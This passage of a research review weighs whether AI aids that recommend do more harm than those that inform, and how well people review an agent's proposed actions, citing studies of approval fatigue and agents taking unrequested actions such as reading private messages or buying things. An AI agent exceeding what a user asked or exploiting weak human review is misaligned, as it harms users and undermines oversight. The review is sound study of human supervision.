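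### Wrong facts without a recommendation

A language model can also mislead people who make the choice themselves. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people researched and compared products using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on a language model. The products were cars, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which reviews such experiments. People using the language model finished faster. Their choices were about as accurate as the other group's when the model's information was reliable, but they relied on that information too much when it was wrong.

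Ordinary search is an approximate manual baseline here. If the model didn't improve accuracy when it was right, then *R* − *M* is close to zero, and almost the whole right-to-wrong drop is a shortfall, assuming that the questions the model got wrong were no harder than the rest. The model exposed people to that risk while making them faster but no more accurate.

In a second experiment, researchers coloured the parts of the model's replies that were likely to be wrong. People then spotted more of the false information and made better decisions.

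These experiments show that withholding a recommendation doesn't make a language model safe. No group received the same false facts along with a suggested car, so it's unclear whether a recommendation would have done more harm. Information and recommendations may also be hard to separate in such a tool, since a user who can ask about fuel economy can usually ask which car to buy.

### Assistants that comment on the user's own plan

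An assistant could wait for the user's plan and then comment on it. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with direct recommendations. In the study, 21 people, nearly all with investing experience, were asked to build a portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old from 31 funds. One assistant, RecommendAI, suggested which funds to buy or sell. With the other, ExtendAI, people first wrote down their plan and their reasons, and the assistant added comments on matters such as risk and overlap between funds. Each person used both assistants, in random order, at different stages of the task.

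| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing how the portfolio performed | 43% | 67% |

People took 45% of their trades directly from RecommendAI's suggestions. With ExtendAI, 23% of trades were not in the person's original plan. These percentages aren't comparable measures of influence, because the 23% includes only changes of mind, while the 45% may include trades that people would have made anyway.

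The portfolios differed little between the two assistants. Those made with ExtendAI were slightly more diversified across countries and those made with RecommendAI across sectors, but both differences were much smaller than the variation between people. Reicherts and colleagues report only descriptive statistics because the study was exploratory.

ExtendAI's users did more work before they traded. They spent about eight minutes writing their plans, which may explain why they examined more funds. The study had no group that wrote plans without receiving comments, so the benefit could come entirely from the writing rather than from the language model.

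The experiment provides little evidence about wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors and the task had no single correct portfolio. The portfolio people built without an assistant is a poor manual baseline, because they always built it first and under different market conditions. Comments can also do harm. A false claim that two funds overlap could persuade an investor to abandon a sound plan, just as wrong advice persuaded some physicians to abandon a correct answer.

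Reicherts and colleagues describe an aviation experiment by Zhang and colleagues that comes closer to comparing wrong recommendations with wrong information, though apparently not with a language model. One aid recommended an airport, while another gave pilots continuous support by showing relevant information at a glance and highlighting problems at nearby airports. Pilots accepted the continuous support more readily, and it caused less over-reliance. Combining the two made decisions faster. These results favour information over recommendations, but less over-reliance on bad advice does not show that people would make fewer bad decisions when the information is false.

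### Approving what an agent proposes

Some assistants, known as agents, can also run commands, edit files or send messages, and many ask a person for permission first. That person is in a similar position to an operator using the life-support aid that carried out repairs once the operator approved them, except that an agent may ask for permission dozens of times in a session.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its programming agent approve 97% of requests for permission. Most requests are probably safe and deserve approval, so this rate doesn't show how many dangerous ones users miss. Measuring that requires knowing which requests are dangerous.

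Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The study had no unaided group, but probably few programmers would have typed such a command on their own. Nearly every approval was therefore a harm that the agent's proposal made possible. In diagnosis, by contrast, unaided physicians often make the same mistake as the assistant.

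The figures come from a company explaining why it had replaced most requests for permission with the automated check. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands and doesn't show how often the automated check blocks safe ones. Even if testers had caught four times as many dangerous commands in real projects, they would still have missed almost half.

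Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much higher rate of detection. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or rejected every action. In another, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants in a third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for kinds of action such as spending money.

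| How the agent got permission | Unrequested actions approved when people were asked | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model referred some actions to the person | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The rules did little to settle matters in advance, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. When the agent then asked, they usually agreed. Some of the high approval rate in that group may reflect who was left to ask, since people who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests. But the group also blocked fewer unrequested actions overall, and that figure includes the ones its rules stopped. (Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment, which makes the comparison a little less secure.)

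An unrequested action is also less serious than a dangerous one. When people decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have welcomed the help. Without that action, the approval rate in the group falls from 40% to 32%.

People in that group therefore caught about 60% of the bad proposals, compared with 14% in Anthropic's study. Fatigue can't explain the whole gap, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session. Bad proposals were much rarer in Anthropic's study, with one per session compared with seven out of 18 in Yan's, so the testers had less reason to expect them. Yan's participants also read a plain description of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

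*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and finds that inadequate user review contributed in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without asking. In 31, the request for approval showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

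Such a request is almost purely a command display. A pilot told to "pull back" also felt the controls shake, but a programmer may see nothing on the screen that would reveal the error. Describing the effect ("this will delete 40 files") would add the missing status information. Yan's results suggest this could help, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that it does.

People may also examine some proposals more closely than others. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may be easier to judge than commands. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure errors caught.

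People may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, so a high approval rate does not show that they trust the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic data in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may therefore have shifted some of their supervision from approving actions to watching for problems, which an approval rate does not measure.

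### The comparisons still to run

None of these language-model experiments gave one group false information, a second group the same information with a recommendation, and a third group no assistant. The hospital record with the missing blood thinner would suit such a test. Some doctors would get only the original record, others would also get the faulty summary, and others would get the record and the summary with a recommended diagnosis, treatment or both. Every doctor could consult the record, so the researchers could see how the summary and the recommendations affected both checking and the final decision.

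Agents need a separate test because the information can concern either the situation or the effect of the proposed action. Researchers could give two groups of programmers the same false report about a folder, such as that it contains only temporary files. One group would decide what to do with the folder, and the other would approve or reject the agent's proposal to delete it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) varied whether people could edit an agent's plan and whether they supervised each step, on tasks such as booking flights and paying a credit-card bill. But the agent always wrote the first plan, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people never receive a proposal.

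The evidence is also uneven across professions. The experiments that gave professionals wrong advice were all in medicine, the investment experiment had no planted errors, and the programming figures measure approval of commands. None of these experiments tested lawyers, who might rely on an assistant for both the facts of earlier cases and advice on what to argue.

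## Why a wrong recommendation often costs more, and when it does not

None of the language-model experiments compared a wrong recommendation with the same error presented as information. Several older experiments and one on predictive AI came closer to that comparison, but their results disagree.

| Task | Participants | What the aids showed | Failure | Measure of cost | Did the recommendation cost more? |
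|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identification (Crocoll and Coury) | Four groups | Status, a recommendation, or both | Wrong output | Performance when the aid was wrong | Yes |
| In-flight icing (Sarter and Schroeder) | 27 pilots | Where the ice was, or what to do | Wrong output | Right-to-wrong drop, with some baseline data | Yes, by an uncertain amount |
| Targeting (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman) | 18 people | Details of each pairing, or the best pairings | Wrong output | Mainly the right-to-wrong drop | Yes at 80% reliability; both did harm at 60% |
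| Crisis hotline (Adam and colleagues) | 438 clinicians, 516 lay people | A flag or an instruction | Biased output | Disparity in police calls, with an unaided group | Yes |
| Flight re-planning (Layton and colleagues) | 30 pilots | The cost of the pilot's own route, or a proposed route | Poor proposal, accurate information | Share choosing the poor route | Possibly, but chance could explain it |
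| Visual search (Galster and colleagues) | 24 people in the first of two experiments | A location, "fire" or "no fire", or both | Wrong output | Pooled accuracy, then the right-to-wrong drop | Mixed: the location cue had the larger drop |
| Trauma care (Mastrianni and colleagues) | 35 trauma staff | Findings, with or without a recommendation | Wrong recommendation, accurate findings | Comparison with unaided accuracy | Little sign of it |
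| Life support (Manzey and colleagues) | 56 students | A diagnosis, with or without actions | Wrong output | Shortfall against the manual baseline | No clear difference |
| Life support, last block | The same students | The same aids, then none | Loss of the aid | Control of the oxygen by hand | Only if the aid had also carried out the actions |
| Life support at night | 32 students | A diagnosis, or a diagnosis and a repair | Wrong output | Share misled | No clear difference |

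A good explanation must account for the life-support results as well as the targeting and hotline results. Three explanations are plausible, and each fits some rows of the table better than others.

### People who don't choose may learn less

People who receive a recommendation can skip the work of understanding the situation, which they would otherwise need to do before choosing an action. They may then know too little to notice when the recommendation is wrong. If this is the main reason wrong recommendations often do more harm than wrong information, people who have relied on recommendations should also do badly when they lose the aid.

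After losing their aid, people in the life-support task who had received a diagnosis and advice controlled the oxygen about as well as those who had received only a diagnosis. In the experiment by Wickens and colleagues, which had no information aid for comparison, missing advice did much less harm than wrong advice. Evidently, people could still work out much of the answer without advice to follow.

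A narrower version of the explanation has more support, which is that a recommendation may leave people's general skill intact but stop them from noticing something about the case in front of them. In the flight-planning experiment, pilots who drew their own route past the Portland storms looked closely at where it turned. Most of those given a finished route did not, and they missed a fact on the map even though they still knew how to plan a flight.

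This version also predicts that a recommendation will influence people less if they have already formed a view. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) cites two studies, one by Green and Chen and one by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people followed an algorithm more when they saw its advice first than when they had to give a provisional judgement beforehand. Forming a judgement may have made people examine the case, or it may only have made them reluctant to change their answer.

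Learning less can't easily explain the hotline results, though. Everyone read the same short summary, so people had little more to discover by working out the response themselves. The instruction still influenced them much more than the flag did.

### The assessment may be out of sight

A recommendation may also do more harm because people can't see what it is based on. A pilot who reads "ice on the tailplane" can compare that with the shaking in the controls, but one who reads only "pull back" must first work out which kind of icing calls for that response. If this explains the extra harm, showing the assessment beside the recommendation should remove it.

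The aircraft-identification experiment is the best evidence against this. People who saw both status information and a recommendation still did markedly worse than people who saw only the status information. In the first visual-search experiment, accuracy also fell at lower reliability when people had both cues. The icing experiment can't settle the question, because published descriptions differ on whether the command display also showed where the ice was.

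Explaining the advice doesn't necessarily help either. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) tested Caskade, an aid that recommends which way to steer a ship. On eight trials, the aid recommended the worse manoeuvre. People followed it 60.6% of the time with a more transparent version of the aid and 51.3% with the ordinary version. The difference could easily be due to chance. But the 95% interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from about 8 points lower with the transparent version to 26 points higher, so transparency is unlikely to have made people much less willing to follow wrong advice.

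People rejected Caskade's advice about 43% of the time when it was wrong and 25% of the time when it was right, so they could sometimes tell wrong advice from right. Extra information may help only if it improves that ability. The surveillance planners in an earlier experiment benefited from seeing the conditions that made a plan doubtful. An explanation of the aid's reasoning, however, may simply make a wrong answer look well supported.

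The hotline results fit the hidden-assessment explanation better. People could compare the claim "risk of violence" with the summary they had just read, while the instruction to call the police gave them no such claim to check. Hiding the assessment probably adds to the harm in some tasks, but showing it is not enough to make a recommendation safe.

### Being wrong against advice may feel worse

Both explanations concern what people know. A recommendation could also change how much they mind making a particular mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess turn this idea into a mathematical model of someone choosing between a safe action and a risky one.

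Suppose a doctor can order a test, which is the safe action, or send the patient home, which is the risky one. Let *c*<sub>I</sub> be the cost of a needless test and *c*<sub>II</sub> the cost of sending home someone who is ill. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the doctor should send the patient home when the probability of illness is at most

*p*\* = *c*<sub>I</sub> / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub>).

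If missing an illness is four times as bad as ordering a needless test, this cutoff is 20%.

The model's key assumption is that the doctor bears an extra cost only after going against the recommendation *and* turning out to be wrong. Going against it and being right costs nothing extra, and neither does following it and being wrong. Let Δ<sub>II</sub> be the extra cost of sending home an ill patient when the program recommended a test, and Δ<sub>I</sub> the extra cost of a needless test when it recommended sending the patient home. The doctor's cutoff now depends on the recommendation:

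| Recommendation | Cutoff for sending the patient home |
|---|---|
| Test | *c*<sub>I</sub> / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub> + Δ<sub>II</sub>) |
| Send home | (*c*<sub>I</sub> + Δ<sub>I</sub>) / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub> + Δ<sub>I</sub>) |

The extra cost could come from other people, since a doctor who missed an illness after ignoring a program's advice might find a malpractice claim harder to defend. It could also come from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. The doctor may treat the result of following the recommendation as the normal outcome, and anything worse as a loss. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if losses count λ times as much as gains, Δ<sub>I</sub> = (λ − 1)*c*<sub>I</sub> and Δ<sub>II</sub> = (λ − 1)*c*<sub>II</sub>.

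If losses from going against the program's recommendation count double for the doctor, the 20% cutoff for testing falls to 11% when the program recommends a test and rises to 33% when it recommends sending the patient home. Suppose a patient has a 15% chance of illness, after the doctor has allowed for everything the recommendation reveals. If a needless test is a loss of 1 unit and a missed illness is a loss of 4, the expected loss is 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 from sending the patient home and 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 from testing, so the doctor should send the patient home. But if the program recommended a test, the doctor's own expected loss from sending the patient home doubles to 1.20, so the doctor orders the test.

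Over-adherence of this kind makes people more accurate when the recommendation is right and less accurate when it is wrong, which widens the gap in accuracy between the two cases. In the model, the harm outweighs the benefit because people set aside their own good evidence, and they can end up doing worse than they would with no recommendation. The effect is strongest when people are in doubt and vanishes when they are certain, because someone who can't be wrong has no extra penalty to fear.

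### Recommendations that told judges nothing new

Unlike the other two explanations, the model predicts that a recommendation can change what people do even when it gives them no new information and hides none. Kentucky's bail reform tested something close to this, because judges could already see each defendant's risk level when the state added recommendations.

Albright also looked at defendants whose low risk was obvious because they faced only misdemeanour charges and had no earlier convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from the risk level, yet release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. She also cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), which found that when a mistake in calculating sentencing guidelines made the recommended sentence too high or too low, it affected the sentence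 the judge gave. This is direct evidence that wrong recommendations influence professionals, but it doesn't show whether a wrong fact about the defendant would have influenced them less.

McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that when people can already see a risk score, adding a recommendation only distorts their decisions. This holds if the aid's designer and the person using it agree on how bad each kind of mistake is. Kentucky's legislators probably thought judges worried too little about jailing people unnecessarily, and a recommendation that corrects for such a disagreement can improve decisions.

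Fear of blame is a less likely reason in the laboratory, because nobody in the hotline experiment faced a lawsuit or an audit for ignoring the model. Loss aversion or deference to an instruction could still have influenced the participants, but the experiment can't separate the two.

The model also assumes that people's own evidence is fixed. It therefore can't explain why a recommendation would make them look at less evidence, as the pilots did in the Portland problem, or why some life-support operators looked at a reading and failed to register it. One operator followed the false diagnosis even though he knew all the evidence against it, which doesn't fit the model if he was certain of what the evidence meant. McLaughlin and Spiess describe a variant in which every departure from the recommendation carries a penalty, even a correct one, so people may follow advice they know is wrong.

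The model could explain the null result in the life-support task. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a risk score can act as an implicit recommendation, as when a doctor treats a high score as advice to order a test. A diagnosis with only one possible repair would work the same way. An operator who wrongly rejected it would have gone against the aid as clearly as one who rejected a written instruction.

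### When to expect a gap

The best guide to whether a recommendation will add harm is how much people still have to decide once they believe the information. In the life-support task, they had nothing left to decide. In the hotline task, people who believed the flag still had to decide how much risk justified calling the police, and in the targeting task they still had to compare 18 pairings. In both of those tasks, the recommendation replaced a decision that people would otherwise have made themselves.

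Wrong information can mislead people as much as a wrong recommendation when it already amounts to the answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which a supposed AI suggested a category but no treatment. Moderately experienced radiologists rated 81.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong.

The icing experiment is harder to fit into this pattern. The location of the ice determines the correct recovery, so the command display should have added little. But few pilots had practised recovering from a tailplane stall, and some may not have known what to do once they knew where the ice was. A display's effect therefore depends on whether the user knows which action follows from the assessment, so the same display could work as a recommendation for an expert and only as information for a novice.

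An aid's reliability probably matters too, but the evidence is inconsistent. The targeting experiment found a clearer gap at 80% reliability than at 60%. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) reports that people trusted a highly reliable aid more and were better at accepting its correct advice, but rejected its wrong advice about as often as people with a less reliable aid. Reliability would affect the gap only if it changed how readily people follow recommendations more than how readily they follow information, which an experiment that varies only the reliability of advice can't test.

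According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they first expect it to be flawless. The timing of errors may therefore matter as much as their number. The mammography researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In the second life-support experiment, a single early error made people much less likely to follow the aid when it erred again. A wrong recommendation is therefore likely to do the most harm when it is the first error someone sees.

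Time pressure can increase the harm from either kind of aid. In the visual-search task, a wrong location wasted search time, while in the targeting task, accepting the recommended pairing saved people a lot of work. The difference in harm between wrong recommendations and wrong information should widen when choosing takes most of the time, and narrow or reverse when finding something does. More time doesn't guarantee safety, since some pilots accepted the poor Cheyenne route even with about 20 minutes to plan.

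People also need independent evidence that is easy to check. This favours information aids, because a claim about the situation is often easier to check than a claim about what to do. In the visual-search task, for example, the location cue was easier to check than the "fire" cue. But the advantage disappears if people look at the evidence without taking it in. Most of the people misled in the first life-support experiment had opened every reading they needed.

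### What the comparisons mix together

These conditions are still tentative because the experiments differ in several ways at once. Most decision aids give an assessment as well as a recommendation, so the comparisons usually test the effect of adding a recommendation to information. A display that replaces the information with a recommendation, such as one that shows only "pull back", could have a different effect.

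The aids also differ in how complete an answer they give, even when they are equally reliable. The decision aid gave the more complete answer in the virtual-reality experiment, while the location cue did in the visual-search task.

Errors that look equivalent can also have different consequences. In the targeting task, every wrong recommended pairing was a wrong answer, but not every wrong distance led to one. This makes information look safer than it would if every wrong distance pointed to a wrong pairing.

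Experiments that plant only false cues don't measure the harm done when an information aid fails to warn of a real problem. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a test of alerts for prescribing errors. Correct alerts reduced these errors by 58.8%, while incorrect decision support increased them by 86.6%. When the system failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no alerts at all. They also made commission errors by acting on false alerts. Omission errors were somewhat more common, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of three conditions.

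Small samples make this worse, because researchers may attribute a chance result to a feature of the task. The four conditions above fit the table partly because they were drawn from it. The table has only ten rows, which differ in many ways, so other sets of conditions would probably fit about as well.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A modified life-support task could remove most of these problems. Half of the faults would have one possible repair. The other half would have two, and the right choice would depend on the oxygen reserve. Everyone would learn the rule for choosing between the two repairs and could see the reserve on the screen.

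The researchers would randomly assign people to receive no aid, a diagnosis, a recommended repair, or both. Everyone would have learned the rule that links each diagnosis to a repair. The recommendation would always follow that rule, so adding it to the diagnosis would supply no new information. After a run of correct outputs, the aid would misdiagnose one fault. Anyone who believed the false diagnosis and applied the rule correctly would choose the same wrong repair that the aid recommended to the other groups, with the same damage. The unaided group would face the same fault and provide the manual baseline.

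The main comparison would be between people who see only a diagnosis and people who see both a diagnosis and a recommendation. If a recommendation adds harm only when it replaces a real choice, the two groups should differ on faults with two possible repairs but not on faults with one. If the harm comes from hiding the diagnosis, people who see only a recommendation should follow it more often than people who see both.

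The researchers could test the McLaughlin and Spiess model by making half of the people with each aid lose extra money for a wrong repair that went against the aid's output. The penalty should make them follow the aid more when the readings leave some doubt, but not when the readings are conclusive. A final block without the aid would test whether people who had received recommendations had learned less about the system. Recording which readings people opened, and asking them what those readings showed, would distinguish people who didn't look from people who looked and were still misled.

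Such an experiment would need about 170 people per group, roughly 12 times as many as in the first life-support experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 55% of people misled. To show that a 15-point gap exists for faults with two repairs but not for faults with one, it would need about twice that number for each combination of aid and type of fault.

Giving each person several wrong outputs would reduce these numbers, but people would probably become more careful after the first. Recruiting online would be easier, and the hotline study reached 954 people that way. But the life-support students trained for four and a half hours, so an online version would need a simpler task, without evidence so obvious that nobody followed the wrong output.

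## Deciding whether a system should inform, recommend or act

Designers can't wait for an experiment that large before deciding what an aid should do. Many of the researchers who ran the existing experiments advise caution about recommendations. Designers can apply that advice more easily if they know roughly how often an aid must be right for its help to outweigh its harm, which they can estimate with a short calculation.

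### What researchers advise

Sarter and Schroeder preferred status displays for high-risk work because these displays brought more robust benefits and seemed less vulnerable to automation bias. They made an exception only for perfectly reliable aids. Hardly any aid is perfectly reliable, so their advice, taken literally, would rule out nearly every recommendation, even from aids that are rarely wrong.

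Parasuraman and colleagues leave more room for judgement. They propose a model in which designers consider how an aid will affect people's workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then how reliable it is and how much harm a wrong decision would do. They would leave more of the decision to the person as the stakes rise. This is sensible if the main danger is a wrong recommendation, but correct help is also most valuable when the stakes are high. A rule based only on the harm from errors could therefore deprive people of an aid where they need it most.

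Another precaution, based on the targeting experiment, is to let users inspect the raw data behind a recommendation. Checking should also take as few steps as possible. In the life-support task, Manzey and colleagues found that people completed 97.6% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough to test a diagnosis, 93.1% when they needed three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to change a setting. But easy checks won't protect people who look at a reading without taking it in.

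### How reliable an aid has to be

One way to weigh rare errors against frequent benefits is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used this expected-value method to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. The choice depends on how often each one misses a real failure or raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

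As an invented example, suppose nurses miss 20% of sepsis cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of patients without sepsis. A monitor misses only 5% of cases but raises a false alarm for 4% of the other patients. If a missed case is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the total cost of mistakes in 10,000 checks, counted in false alarms, is:

| How common sepsis is | Nurses | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
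| 1 check in 100 | 2,099 | 896 |
| 1 check in 10,000 | 120 | 405 |

The monitor is a better choice than the nurses on a ward where sepsis is common and a worse one where it is rare, even though each has the same error rates on both wards.

In this example, the hospital has to choose between the nurses and the monitor. Sheridan and Parasuraman note that the method can also compare different modes of automation, and the same reasoning applies to people who work with an aid. Let *B* be the aid's benefit when it is right, measured as the gain in accuracy over the manual baseline. Let *C* be its cost when it is wrong, which is the shortfall against that baseline. If the aid is right in a share *r* of cases, it changes average accuracy by

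*rB* − (1 − *r*)*C*.

The aid breaks even when this equals zero, which happens at a reliability of

*r*\* = *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Above *r*\*, people do better with the aid than without it. (This formula gives the earlier break-even figures of about 83% for the icing aid and 53% for the dermatology assistant.)

In the life-support experiment, people with an aid diagnosed about 100% of faults correctly when it was right, compared with 91% for people without one, so *B* is about 9 points. The false diagnosis left people with an aid about 36 points below the baseline, so

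*r*\* = 36 / (9 + 36) = 80%.

This treats every mistake as equally serious. If the cases the aid gets wrong matter five times as much as the others, *C* counts as 180 points and *r*\* rises to about 95%. The aids in the experiment correctly diagnosed 18 of 19 faults, also about 95%. They raised average accuracy by nearly 7 points when all faults count equally, but gave roughly no net benefit if the misdiagnosed fault mattered five times as much as each of the others.

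### Why 80% is not a general threshold

The estimate of *C* comes from one fault and 56 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 52 points, so even if *B* is exactly 9, the break-even reliability could be from about 46% to 85%.

A more basic problem is that *C* depends on *r*. Manzey and colleagues measured the harm from a false diagnosis that came after 18 correct ones. An aid that was right only 80% of the time would probably have made three or four mistakes by then, and people would have been more careful. In the second life-support experiment, one early false diagnosis cut the share of people misled by a later one to 2 in 44. That is no worse than the error rate among unaided people in the first experiment, where 1 in 14 got the misdiagnosed fault wrong.

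If *C* is close to zero, the aid can break even at very low reliability. But people who check everything because they distrust the aid have to do much of the work themselves and lose some of its benefit, so *B* may fall along with *C*.

The error could run in the opposite direction for an aid that is almost always right. People who had used it for years might follow a false diagnosis even more readily than the students did. In the worst case, everyone would follow it, and *C* would equal the unaided group's 93% accuracy on that fault.

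| | All cases matter equally | Wrong cases matter five times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as measured (*C* = 36 points) | 80% | 95% |
| Everyone follows the wrong aid (*C* = 93 points) | 91% | 98% |

The 91% comes from assuming that people always do what the aid suggests. They are then right exactly as often as the aid is, so it has to be more accurate than they are without it. A designer who doesn't know how carefully people will check could use this worst case as a cautious standard. A better method is to measure *B* and *C* by testing people with an aid that errs about as often as it will in use, for long enough that they get used to it.

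### When to add a recommendation

A designer who has already decided to provide information needs to know whether a recommendation would improve it. The manual baseline drops out of this comparison. Let *G* be the extra accuracy that the recommendation brings when the aid is right, and *H* the extra accuracy it costs when the aid is wrong. If both aids are equally reliable, the recommendation is worth adding when

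*r* > *H* / (*G* + *H*).

The choice between informing and recommending depends heavily on why a wrong recommendation does more harm than wrong information. In the earlier example, pilots always believe a status display but choose the matching recovery only 90% of the time. *G* and *H* are both 10 points, so the recommendation is the better choice whenever the aid is right more than half the time. The status display would do less harm when wrong, but only because pilots sometimes fail to choose the recovery that matches it, which is a poor reason to prefer it.

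If the recommendation makes people check less, *H* can be much larger than *G*. Based on the icing data, the command display could have added at most about 22 points of harm. If it also prevented 5 points' worth of stalls when it was right (an invented figure), the break-even reliability would be 22/27, or about 81%. Counting wrong cases as five times as serious raises that to about 96%.

So Sarter and Schroeder's standard of perfect reliability is stricter than the calculation requires. As long as a correct recommendation adds something to the information, it becomes worthwhile at some reliability below 100%. When it adds nothing, as was nearly true in the life-support task, even a small extra harm rules it out.

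### The value of speed and a lighter workload

These formulas count only accuracy, which leaves out much of the case for recommendations. In the targeting task, correct decision aids made people faster as well as more accurate. When there is little time, a slow choice can be as bad as a wrong one. For example, a pilot gains little from knowing where the ice is if the aircraft stalls before they have worked out how to recover.

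An aid can also free people to do other work. In the life-support experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that people given the acting aid immediately got better at recording the carbon dioxide level on time. People with the diagnosis aid or the advice aid improved more slowly, and people with no aid hardly improved. Workload ratings fell in every group after the first block, but they fell most with the acting aid.

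Most of this relief seems to have come from the machine carrying out the actions, since the advice aid saved no time over the diagnosis aid. A recommendation should save more effort when people would otherwise have to compare many options, as in targeting. The acting aid also had a drawback, because workload rose most for its users when the experimenters took the aids away.

### Asking for approval or acting alone

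A system that can recommend an action can often carry it out too. If it acts without asking, every wrong choice takes effect, and its error rate is 1 − *r*. If a person reviews each recommendation, the error rate depends on how good the reviewer is. Suppose the reviewer accepts a share *a* of wrong recommendations and rejects a share *b* of right ones. The error rate is then

(1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*.

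Review therefore reduces errors only if

*b* < (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) / *r*.

If a system is 95% reliable and a reviewer catches half of its errors, the reviewer does more harm than good by rejecting more than about 2.6% of its good recommendations (0.05 × 0.5 / 0.95), or one in 38. Good recommendations are 19 times as common as bad ones in this example, so even a careful reviewer has many more chances to reject a good recommendation than to correct a bad one.

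The life-support experiment suggests that people can meet this standard. Users of the acting aid accepted the false diagnosis 36% of the time and almost never rejected a correct one. The aid was wrong in 1 of 19 diagnoses, so their review would have cut the error rate from 5.3% to about 1.9%.

The calculation makes several assumptions, and some of them matter a great deal:

- *The reviewer knows what to do instead.* Someone who rejects a wrong treatment may choose another wrong one. If reviewers find the right action only 70% of the time after rejecting a wrong one, the limit on *b* falls from 2.6% to 1.8%.
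- *Both mistakes are equally bad.* Often they are not. If a wrong action does ten times as much harm as a needless rejection, the limit rises to about 26%.
- *Waiting does no harm.* In this example, even a reviewer who never rejects a good recommendation prevents errors in only 2.5% of cases. If the wait for approval does equal harm more often than that, the system should act at once.
- *The system is equally reliable either way.* A program may perform worse when nobody is there to supply missing facts or notice that conditions have changed.

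Whether users should review a programming agent's commands depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In Anthropic's study, professional testers let about 86% of dangerous commands through. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and that users also refuse 1% of safe requests. Review is then worthwhile only if a dangerous command does more than about 70 times as much harm as a needless refusal. A command that deletes a company's records easily meets that threshold, since a needless refusal may waste only a minute, but a command that creates a few unwanted files does not.

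Review is more useful when the system can identify doubtful cases. A system might act alone on the easy cases and refer the hard ones, where it is right only 70% of the time, to a reviewer. If the reviewer catches half of its errors on the hard cases, they can reject up to 21% of its good recommendations there and still reduce the error rate. People may also pay more attention to a few doubtful cases than to a long run of sound ones. But the system will still act on its confident errors, so the designer has to measure how often it makes them.

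### Automation bias in European law

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the human oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. A company that supplies a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The company must also enable them to remain aware that they may rely on the output too much, which the Act calls automation bias, particularly when the system provides "information or recommendations" for a person's decision.

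Article 14 therefore treats both information and recommendations as possible sources of automation bias. This fits the life-support result and means a company can't avoid the requirement just by removing the recommendation from the screen. But the article doesn't specify which kind of output designers should choose or limit how many wrong outputs an overseer may accept.

Awareness alone may offer little protection, just as the warning offered little in the life-support experiment. Seeing the aid make a mistake protected people better, so a company could let overseers practise on planted errors of the kind they will face. This practice would also let the company estimate *a* and *b*.

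These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. The date for high-risk AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028. The Annex III rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. Lawmakers postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight bodies.

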